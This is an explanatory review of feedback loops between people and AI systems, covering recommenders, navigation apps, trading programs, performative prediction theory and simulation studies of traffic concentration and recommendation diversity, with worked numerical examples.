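# Feedback loops between human groups and AI systems: how each shapes the other, and what this means for the safety of mixed institutions

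## What a human–AI feedback loop is

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output affects its later input. In a human–AI feedback loop, part of that process runs through people and part through an algorithm. On a video platform, for example, visitors choose what to watch, and the platform records each choice. Engineers use the records to train a recommender, a program that predicts which videos a given visitor will like and puts them at the top of the page. Visitors pay most attention to the top of the page, so the ranking affects what they watch next. Those choices are recorded too, so the next version of the recommender learns from behaviour that the previous version helped to produce.

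Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, built their account of the subject around this circuit. They define human–AI coevolution as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". They grant that technology and society have always shaped each other, as with print, radio and television, and that librarians and friends made recommendations long before computers did. Their claim is that AI recommenders have magnified five things at the same time:

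- pervasiveness: recommenders run on every kind of online platform, from social media to shops and maps;
- persuasiveness: detailed data on individuals allow personal suggestions, which people are more inclined to follow;
- traceability: platforms keep a lasting record of what the system suggested and what the person then did;
- speed: a company can retrain a model with little or no human oversight, and the model delivers suggestions at once;
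- complexity: huge numbers of users interact with huge numbers of items.

This argument describes what has changed but doesn't measure how much. Traceability arguably matters most for the loop, because retraining requires a record of who took the advice, and a librarian kept no such record.

### The slow route and the fast route

The recommender in the example changes only when engineers retrain it. On this slow route, engineers turn records of behaviour into a dataset and train a new model on it, so each cycle of the loop takes as long as the interval between trainings. Outsiders seldom know that interval, which Pedreschi and colleagues list among the facts that researchers lack.

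On the fast route, the model or rule stays the same, without retraining, but its output changes as people act because their current behaviour is part of its input. A navigation app, for example, recommends a route based on travel times. When drivers take that route, the travel times change, and so does the recommendation. *Human-AI Coevolution*, a 2023 preprint of the same article by Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, describes how Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways in 2017 and into the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where residents could not get out of their driveways.

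Trading programs can complete the loop far more quickly. A program with a momentum rule buys whatever has recently risen and sells whatever has recently fallen. When people buy a share, its price goes up. The program then buys because the price has risen, which pushes it higher, and people watching the market see a bigger rise than their own orders would have caused. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a review of research on investors, note that momentum strategies can exaggerate price movements and add to volatility. They were writing about investors in general, but the rule is the same when software applies it.

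A company that freezes its model stops the slow route but leaves the fast one running. Many systems could use both, such as a trading model that reacts to prices all day and is retrained at night.

People can also spread a machine's output themselves. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes how readers pick up machine-written phrases, reuse them, and in time find them in official documents. This social circuit runs whether or not anyone retrains a model. It also causally precedes retraining, because it determines what text the next training set will contain. The paper is conceptual, and it uses existing studies of AI-assisted writing to illustrate the mechanism, not to prove its full reach.

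### What makes a loop collective

Someone who uses an assistant that remembers past requests is in a feedback loop too, but a private one. The loop becomes collective when one person's behaviour alters what the system does to other people. This can happen through pooled data, as when a platform trains one recommender on everybody's choices, or through a shared resource such as a road or a market price.

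Pedreschi and colleagues concentrate on recommenders that serve large parts of the population at once. Diagnostic tools, self-driving cars and tutoring programs mostly deal with one person at a time, though they expect that these could also scale up. The number of users can change the kind of effect a system has as well as its size. In a traffic simulation they cite, navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise carbon dioxide emissions once the adoption rate, the share of drivers following the app, passed a threshold. An experiment with one driver and one app could not have detected this effect.

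Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the research has looked at a single person with a single system, whereas in practice people deal with several AI systems and those systems mediate between many people. *Socioduality* (2026), which examines bounded exchanges between a person and an AI system, takes the compatible view that coevolution does not reduce to a series of such exchanges and that an exchange need not leave any lasting change.

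### Positive and negative feedback

Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback counteracts it. The terms don't mean good and bad. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that alter what they predict, gives an example of each. If a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. A small early lead in views can then bring more exposure and a larger lead. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it, which makes the prediction wrong.

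Negative feedback is often safe, but the strength and delay of the response matter as well as its direction. If drivers all respond strongly to old traffic information, they can overfill the quiet road and empty the busy one. The same loop can also contain both positive and negative feedback. For example, a rising share price attracts momentum buyers and puts off people who think the share is already overpriced.

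### Three causes of similar behaviour

When many people or programs do the same thing at once, observers tend to call it herding. The term covers behavior with at least three causes, which need different remedies.

Imitation means that a person changes her decision because of what others did. Under Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, an investor herds if she would have invested on her own judgement but holds back after finding that others did, or the reverse. This can be reasonable, since other people may know something she doesn't. The informational cascade is a model of how reasonable imitation goes wrong.

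Suppose several investors decide in turn whether to back a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right with probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. Angela goes first, follows her hint and invests. Bob can infer that her hint was favourable. If his own is favourable he invests, and if it is unfavourable the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests. Claire comes third with an unfavourable hint. Her hint cancels Angela's, but Bob's decision is still weak evidence in favour. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the project is good is (1 + *p*)/3, or about 57 per cent when *p* is 0.7, so she invests despite her own hint. David learns nothing from her choice, because she would have invested either way. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as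 Claire, and they invest whatever their own hints are.

A cascade starts as soon as one option leads by two decisions. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that even when the hints are barely better than coin tosses, the probability that a cascade has begun after four people is above 0.93. When each hint has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 45 per cent error rate of a person who decides alone.

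Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that because Claire was close to indifferent, a small piece of new information can change the decisions of everyone who followed her. They explain that investors can settle on the wrong choice because they see one another's decisions but not one another's hints. If they saw both, they would eventually settle on the right one. The basic model is less suited to markets because it holds the price of the investment fixed, whereas early purchases of a share raise its price and so change the decision that later buyers face.

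In a common response, people act alike because they have received the same information or advice, not because they imitate each other. When interest rates rise suddenly, many investors sell shares, and each might have done so without knowing what the others did. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient. AI adds a new kind of shared input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that the choices developers kept for themselves stayed diverse, while those they handed to a model converged on common defaults. This kind of convergence is not necessarily efficient, because a model's default may be an error that reaches everyone at once, whereas a rise in interest rates is a fact about the world.

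People can also have an incentive to do what others do. In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less money for the remaining depositors, so a depositor who believes the bank is sound still has reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to withdraw theirs. This is true even if she learns nothing from them about the bank's loans, and a reassuring audit may not stop her.

These causes are hard to tell apart in real data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for interpreting clusters of similar trades as herd behaviour, when a common reaction to public announcements could have produced the same clusters. Records of trades and prices show very little about why people traded. Trading programs present the same difficulty, but an investigator with access to a program can run it again with the other traders' actions removed.

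### Model monoculture

Common response persists when many decision-makers rely on one model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice that leaves a whole crop vulnerable to a single pathogen. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the term to decision-makers who use similar models or datasets. Model monoculture in this wider sense means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or closely similar ones.

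Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without the rare shocks that the farming analogy suggests. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. A shared ranking can be more accurate than either firm's own judgement, and each firm can do better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if both kept their independent judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts that considerations of information favour variety when the single algorithm is about as good as each of the alternatives. The case for variety is weaker when one model is much better than the rest.

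Buying models from different suppliers may not add much variety anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 large language models, the programs behind text-writing assistants. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the choice of baseline and of which models and questions to include. The one-third figure assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, but when one wrong answer is very plausible, even independent models would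 tend to choose it.

Monoculture becomes part of a feedback loop only when its surroundings respond to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings change in response to AI agents' choices. At first, the agents agreed as strongly as theories that assume a fixed environment predict, but how long the effects of that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

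### Where the idea comes from

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their history with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him by distinguishing private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which people can act on. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts that year.

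Suppose that 80 per cent of drivers would take a road if the forecast said it would be empty, and 20 per cent would take it if the forecast said every driver would. If the share taking the road falls smoothly as the forecast rises, some forecast in between must match the share that actually turns up. If the share falls in a straight line, that forecast is 50 per cent. A forecaster who keeps adjusting may still never reach it, and drivers may be unhappy with the traffic it produces.

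Scholars in other fields have found loops in which both a description and the thing it describes change. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote in the 1990s about "looping effects", in which classifying people changes them and the changed people then alter the classification. They also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who showed in 2006 that financial models can shape the markets they describe. For example, if enough traders price a contract with the same formula, market prices can move towards the prices it gives.

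In these accounts only people react, and the forecast or formula is a tool they use. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues shifted attention to the tool in 2019. According to Yasseri and colleagues, Rahwan's group proposed that researchers observe and measure the behaviour of intelligent machines directly, much as they would study any other actor. That matters when machines also respond to one another, as automated trading systems do. Pedreschi and colleagues present coevolution as an extension of this programme that studies the loop between people and machines. They want records of what the system recommended, how people reacted and how the company then retrained the model at every turn of the loop. Existing datasets typically contain only the people's choices.

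## When a loop settles, oscillates or runs away

Small disturbances, such as an unusual burst of views on a video or a busier road than normal one morning, constantly enter human–AI loops. Their effect depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied on each trip round the loop. With a gain of 0.5, half the deviation is left after each trip, so the loop settles. With a gain of 1.1, the deviation grows by a tenth each time until it meets some outside limit, such as the number of viewers or the money in a market. With a negative gain, the deviation changes direction on every trip, so the loop oscillates. The swings shrink if the gain is between 0 and −1 and grow if it is below −1.

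### Two calm populations can be unstable together

An example with invented numbers shows why nobody can work out a loop's gain from only one half of it. A group of human traders and a group of trading programs respond to each other's buying. In each round, the amount by which a group's buying exceeds its usual level is half its own excess from the previous round plus 0.6 times the other group's.

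If the traders and the programs cannot see each other, each group's deviation halves every round, from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If they can see each other, each group keeps half of its own deviation and adds 0.6 of the other's. When both start with a deviation of 1, each has a deviation of 1.1 after one round, 1.21 after two and 2.59 after ten. A regulator who tested the two groups separately would pass both, because the deviations grow only when the groups can see each other.

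A short test of the whole market could also mislead the regulator. Suppose that only the people deviate at first, by 1. After one round their deviation has halved to 0.5, as it would have without the programs. But the programs now deviate by 0.6, so the total has risen from 1 to 1.1, and it keeps rising by 10% each round. The people's deviation rises to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73 over the next three rounds and passes its starting value in the eighth round.

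Stability therefore depends on how the two groups are linked. If both groups add 0.4 of the other's deviation instead of 0.6, the joint gain falls to 0.9 and the market settles, although neither group behaves any differently on its own. Weakening one side of the link can be enough. When the people add 0.6 and the programs 0.4, the gain is 0.5 plus the square root of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.99, which is just low enough. The direction of the response also matters. If the people follow the programs but the programs trade against the people, both with strength 0.6, the deviation swings between buying and selling and shrinks by about a fifth each round.

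### Retraining as a loop

In the example the gain is known in advance, but someone has to work it out for a model that engineers retrain on behaviour it has influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) provided the standard theory and introduced the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed, but in their theory it depends on θ.

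The theory describes retraining as repeated risk minimisation. Engineers deploy a model, collect data from the distribution it produces, find the model with the lowest average error on those data, deploy that one, and repeat. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

In the simplest case the model is a single number θ, a published forecast of some average outcome, and the outcome turns out to be 10 + 0.5θ. Engineers who start with a forecast of 0 observe an average of 10, so they forecast 10. The outcome is then 15, so they forecast 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 produces an outcome of 20, and retraining changes nothing. Each retraining halves the remaining gap, so the loop gain is 0.5, the slope of the response. Other slopes give other behaviour:

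| Slope of the response | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | runs away |
| −0.8 | 0, 10, 2, 8.4, 3.3 | oscillates and settles near 5.6 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | oscillates with growing swings |

With a slope of 1.2, the stable forecast is −50, since 10 + 1.2 × (−50) = −50. But retraining never reaches it, because each round multiplies the forecast's distance from −50 by 1.2.

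*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of a positive and a negative slope. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely, so the slope is positive. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, so the slope is negative. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't include an estimate of how steep the slope is in practice.

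### The convergence condition

Most models have many parameters, so a single slope is not enough. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with three quantities in their theorem. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of soil, this would be the average distance the soil must travel to turn one heap into the other. Smoothness, β, limits how strongly a change in the data can alter the correction that training makes to the model. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how steeply the error curves upwards on either side of the best model.

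The proof, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in simplified form, follows one trip round the loop. Take two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*. The corrections that training makes therefore differ by at most βε*d*. Since the error curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models can be no more than βε*d*/γ apart. One round of retraining has multiplied the distance by at most

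ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After *k* rounds, the remaining distance is at most ρᵏ times the original distance. In the forecasting example with squared error, β and γ cancel, and ρ is the size of the slope.

ρ is an upper bound on the loop gain, so a loop with ρ above 1 may still settle. But the condition cannot be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining fails when any one of the assumptions is missing. The need for strong convexity is perhaps the least obvious. If the error is nearly flat around its minimum, a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way, so retraining can fail even when people barely respond to the model.

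They also simulated a lender that predicts which applicants will default, starting with data from a real credit dataset. The simulated applicants then changed details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, while details such as age stayed fixed. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Because the applicants followed a formula, the simulation checks the mathematics but does not estimate how real borrowers behave.

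A loop with a gain below 1 can still settle slowly. With a gain of 0.5, seven retrainings reduce the model's distance from the stable point to less than 1 per cent of its original value. With a gain of 0.95, it takes ninety. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that full convergence comes only in the limit, so in practice engineers stop when the updates become small. In a slow loop, this can mean stopping far from the stable point. With a gain of 0.99, a model whose last update was 0.1 is still 9.9 away.

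### A stable model need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to distinguish stability from optimality. The coin has a feature *x*, equal to +1 or −1, and a model's published probability of heads is 1/2 + θ*x*. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)*x*, where μ is the real connection between the feature and the outcome, and ε is the influence of the published prediction on the coin.

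Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the model is stable when θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.125. When *x* is +1, this model predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 62.5 per cent of the time.

A modeller who takes the influence into account can do better. The average squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. This model predicts heads with a probability of 66.7 per cent, but the coin lands heads only 63.3 per cent of the time. Its average error is still slightly lower, at 0.2333 against 0.2344, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

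Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and contrast it with learning. A video platform can reduce its prediction errors by learning what visitors like, or by steering them towards habits that are easier to predict. Ordinary accuracy figures do not show which of these has happened.

Stability is easier to check than optimality. An engineer can collect current data, fit a new model and see whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is harder to check because data collected under the current model reveal little about how people would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber for this reason. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly to predictions and the error function is well behaved, so the distinction matters most when predictions strongly influence behavior.

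Both definitions concern prediction error, and a model can meet either while harming the people it describes. The hospital mortality model could be stable because doctors would withdraw treatment from the patients it flagged, those patients would die, and the records would confirm the prediction.

### Where the assumptions fail

The basic theory assumes that people respond smoothly and weakly, that the same model always produces the same data, that one model acts alone and that nothing else in the world changes. The smoothness assumption is often the first to fail, because organisations often use cut-offs. A doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a set level, and a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. A small change in the prediction can then cause a jump in the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*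 (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off used by public schools in Wisconsin.

A loop may have no stable point if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is one half or lower, and 0 when it is higher. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so engineers retrain the model to forecast 1, which produces an outcome of 0. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining and never settles, because no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

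When responses are strong, a stable model may exist but be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty changes sharply at ρ = 1. Just above that value, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even when the model is scored by squared error and people's responses are linear. However, the result concerns the worst case with many parameters. In the forecasting example with a slope of 1.2, anyone who knows the slope can quickly calculate the stable point of −50. Engineers might try to force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the error curve more steeply, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the solutions worth finding.

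Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average error over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. If an organisation runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture is stable on average, since no single replacement would have done better on the data the mixture generates. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so it covers both jumps and strong responses.

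Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest batch, has the no-regret property when the error is strongly convex. In the alternating example, it produces forecasts of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, which converge to one half. The engineers then have no reason to change the model, but the outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, so people's behavior is no more stable than before.

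The guarantee also allows what most people would call a runaway, because it applies to parameters within fixed bounds. If the forecast with a slope of 1.2 has a cap of 100, retraining pushes it up to the cap. The outcome there is 130, but the forecast counts as stable because 100 is still the closest permitted value.

Deploying a model takes resources beyond those needed to collect data. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) addresses this with a method that needs far fewer releases. The number of releases grows with the number of parameters, but only slowly with the precision required. If ρ is 1 or less, averaging the parameters of the resulting models gives a single stable model. Earlier methods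 had no guarantee from limited data when ρ was exactly 1. For a system with billions of parameters, the required number of releases would still be enormous, and the method assumes a convex error function, which large neural networks generally lack.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, suppose that a share α of the data comes from a source that may change over time but that the model does not affect. This multiplies the ceiling on the gain by 1 − α. If a quarter of the data in the runaway example came from people who never saw the forecast and whose outcomes averaged 10, the slope would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. Retraining would then settle, but at 100, ten times the average among the people who never saw the forecast. A loop with a gain just under 1 can therefore still move a population a long way before it settles. Lee and Zrnic add that outside data help only if they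 change slowly, because retraining always fits the model to data from the previous round.

Small samples also add noise to every round of retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) deals with this by averaging only the later models, after retraining has run for a while. The method still requires ρ to be below 1.

Several navigation apps influence the same journeys, so the assumption that one model acts alone is wrong for traffic. Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to several models acting at once, and to people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered so far. The guarantee still covers only each company's prediction error, so drivers' trips may not get shorter.

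### Delay on the road

A navigation app can form a loop without being retrained, but its traffic information can be out of date. In another constructed example, 1,000 drivers choose each morning between two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, so an even split gives everyone a 15-minute trip. Some drivers use an app that sends them all to whichever road was faster the previous morning, and the rest split evenly between the two.

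When 20 per cent of drivers use the app, one road gets 600 cars and takes 16 minutes, and the other gets 400 and takes 14. The mean trip is 15.2 minutes. The next day the app's users all move to the other road, and the two roads' numbers swap. When 80 per cent use the app, one road gets 900 cars and takes 19 minutes, the other gets 100 and takes 11, and the mean trip is 18.2 minutes.

Drivers who ignore the app average 15 minutes in both cases, because half of them are on each road. The app's users are always on the slow road, because the app gives them accurate information about yesterday's traffic and their own response has made it wrong by the time they set off. If a share *s* of drivers follows the app, the mean trip takes 15 + 5*s*² minutes, so the harm is tiny when few drivers follow it and rises faster as more do, with no sharp threshold.

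Delay can destabilise a loop even when the strength of the response stays the same. Suppose one road is 100 seconds slower than the other, and each round the app moves enough drivers to shift the gap by 1.2 times the last gap it measured. With current measurements, the gap goes from 100 seconds to −20, 4 and −0.8, where a minus sign means the other road is slower. With measurements one round old, it goes from 100 to −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191, because the second correction is based on the 100-second gap that the first has already removed. With current measurements, this loop settles as long as each correction is less than twice the measured gap, but with a delay of one round, the correction has to be less than the measured gap itself.

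### What traffic simulations have found

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used vehicles' GPS records to estimate the demand for trips, and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers using an app from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and ran each setting ten times, changing which drivers used the app. The other drivers took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly.

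In light traffic the apps mostly reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic the result depended on the adoption rate, the city and the app:

- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80 per cent of drivers followed an app.
- In Milan, the best rates were 60 per cent for Mapbox and 70 per cent for Bing Maps. With Google Maps and TomTom, emissions fell all the way to full adoption, where they were 19 to 22 per cent below the level without apps.
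- In Rome, the best rate ranged from 20 per cent for Bing Maps to 70 per cent for TomTom's eco-routing. High adoption of four of the six services pushed emissions above the level without apps, by 9.1 per cent in the worst case.

Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that, for most services, the environmental benefits vanish once adoption passes a threshold of between 60 and 80 per cent. The individual results fit that range loosely. Several of Rome's turning points came much earlier, and some services in Milan had none, so it would not be safe to apply one city's threshold to another.

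In the two-road example, drivers with perfect knowledge gain nothing from an app, but in the simulations a few well-informed drivers helped by avoiding the poor routes that others chose. Problems arose when too many drivers received the same good advice. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by about 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent in Rome. Traffic moved to highways and main roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network. Their share of emissions in Florence rose from 18 to 36 per cent.

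A simpler experiment helped to identify the cause. On an artificial grid where every car had the same start and destination, higher adoption concentrated the routes, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the benefit levelled off because drivers on the concentrated routes got in one another's way.

Having several navigation services to choose from offered little protection. Their routes overlapped by about 76 per cent on average, and mixing services in the simulation gave similar results to using one. Eco-routing followed the same pattern, since a route that saves fuel for one driver may not do so once thousands take it.

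These simulations show a common response, but not the oscillation in the two-road example. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic for that time of day, and the simulated congestion could not change their advice. They expect that a live loop would concentrate traffic further and that their figures are probably underestimates. A live loop might do this, but it could also reduce concentration by directing drivers away from a road that has filled up. The app might then send those drivers to less suitable roads, as happened in Leonia. Some of the earlier studies that Cornacchia and colleagues review found traffic moving from highways to local streets.

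The earlier simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues cite came from the same group and did examine real-time services. In it, high adoption could lengthen journeys. In Google's simulation of traffic in Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues also cite, travel times were 6.5 per cent shorter and emissions 1.7 per cent lower. Google was assessing its own product, but the results need not conflict, because the benefit depends heavily on how much traffic there is and how many drivers follow the advice.

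Experiments on real roads would be more convincing, but they are hard to run. A navigation company can observe its own users but not the other drivers they delay, and nobody can repeat the same rush hour with a different adoption rate.

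## Systems retrained on the behaviour they have influenced

Shops and streaming services retrain their recommenders, whereas the navigation services in the traffic simulations were not retrained. Outsiders rarely see the companies' full records, so most research on this slow feedback through retraining relies on simulation.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated it using real Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and listening histories from the music site Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. After filtering, they had 1,021 customers and 1,448 items on Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists on Last.fm. On each simulated day, a person makes as many choices as the real person made on that date. Each choice works as follows:

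- With a probability equal to the adoption rate, she follows the recommender. She picks one item from a list of 20, and items with higher scores are more likely to be her pick.
- Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of candidates. Of these, 40 per cent are items popular with everyone, 40 per cent are items she has often chosen before, and 20 per cent are random items that are new to her.

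At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender on both kinds of choice and updated the candidates. They ran this loop for 24 months with eight recommenders and five adoption rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Measuring concentration

Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for income inequality. It is 0 when every item has the same number of sales and close to 1 when one item out of many has nearly all of them. It equals the average difference in sales between all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself, divided by twice the mean. If four items sell 17, 1, 1 and 1 copies, the average difference is 6 and the mean is 5, so the Gini coefficient is 6/10, or 0.6.

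The collective Gini applies this to everyone's choices added together, and the individual Gini applies it to one person's choices. In both cases, a higher number means less diversity.

The collective Gini, a measure of how unequally purchases are spread across items, was 0.71 on Amazon when nobody followed the recommendations of a recommender called SpectralCF and 0.95 when everybody always did. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36 per cent higher at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86 per cent lower. The average overlap between two customers' purchases also more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2.

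On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little, and the overlap between listeners rose by 15 per cent at most. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it. Barlacchi and colleagues link the difference to the sparser Last.fm data, in which listeners have less in common to begin with.

Some of the concentration on Amazon may have little to do with retraining, because a recommender that shows everyone the same few items will concentrate sales even if engineers never retrain it. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 per cent of the items, or about 25. DCN-V2 covered 4 per cent and BPR 7 per cent, while each of the other five covered at least 39 per cent. The three with the narrowest coverage also concentrated purchases most sharply as adoption rose.

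### The diversity paradox

Several earlier studies found that recommenders made each person's choices more varied but the population's choices more concentrated. These effects are compatible, although researchers call the pattern the diversity paradox. Suppose four people each eat out four times a month, three times at their own local restaurant and once at a famous one in the city centre. After they start using a recommender, each person splits their visits equally between the two, so the individual Gini falls from 0.25 to 0. But the famous restaurant now gets eight of the sixteen visits instead of four, so the collective Gini rises from 0.05 to 0.3.

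Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared adoption rates at the end of the two years. At higher adoption rates, individual diversity was much greater on Last.fm and slightly greater on Amazon for most recommenders, while collective diversity on Amazon was lower.

They argue that the apparent gain for individuals comes from comparing end states. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same people from month to month, individual diversity fell throughout, on both datasets and with every recommender. With higher adoption, people started out with more varied choices, but their choices still narrowed over time.

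However, individual diversity also fell when the adoption rate was zero. The recommender can't have caused that, because nobody was following it. One likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws mostly on what is already popular and what the person has chosen before. The researchers update both every month, so popularity and past choices create a feedback loop even without the recommender.

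The right way to judge the recommender's effect is therefore to compare people who follow it with people who don't, at the same date. Barlacchi and colleagues criticise this end-state comparison, which in their model mostly favours the recommender on individual diversity. They are right that it hides a decline over time, but their results don't show that the recommender causes the decline. The case against the recommender is stronger for collective diversity on Amazon, where the Gini coefficient rose faster at higher adoption rates before levelling off.

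The individual Gini is also an odd measure of diversity because it covers only items the person has chosen at least once. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, while someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other things once each scores 0.41 and so counts as less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem on Last.fm, where SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini by spreading people's listening more evenly over music they already knew.

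The Gini coefficient can rise even when habits stay the same. For example, a customer might always have a 60 per cent chance of buying coffee and a 10 per cent chance of buying each of four other items, including tea. Her Gini coefficient would be 0 after one coffee and one tea, but about 0.4 after a hundred purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate the coefficient from each person's consumption history. If that history accumulates from month to month, part of the decline in diversity could be an artefact of the longer record.

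### Separating the recommender from the retraining

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, simulated a similar loop for recommendations of places in a city. They used records from Foursquare, an app for logging visits to places, covering 1,083 people and 23,459 venues in New York. They trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the remaining 94, retraining the recommenders every week.

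For each visit, they kept the type of venue the real person went to, such as a restaurant, and simulated which one the person chose. People who didn't follow the recommender either returned to a place they knew or explored a new one, and they explored less as they got to know more places. Under the formula used, someone who has visited ten places explores 37 per cent of the time, and someone who has visited a hundred explores 23 per cent.

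The results depended heavily on the recommender. When everyone followed MultiVAE, a neural-network recommender, the average individual Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the collective Gini rose by about 47 per cent, to 0.7. ItemKNN, which suggests places similar to those a person has already visited, reduced the collective Gini by about 7 per cent. Results for Tokyo were much the same.

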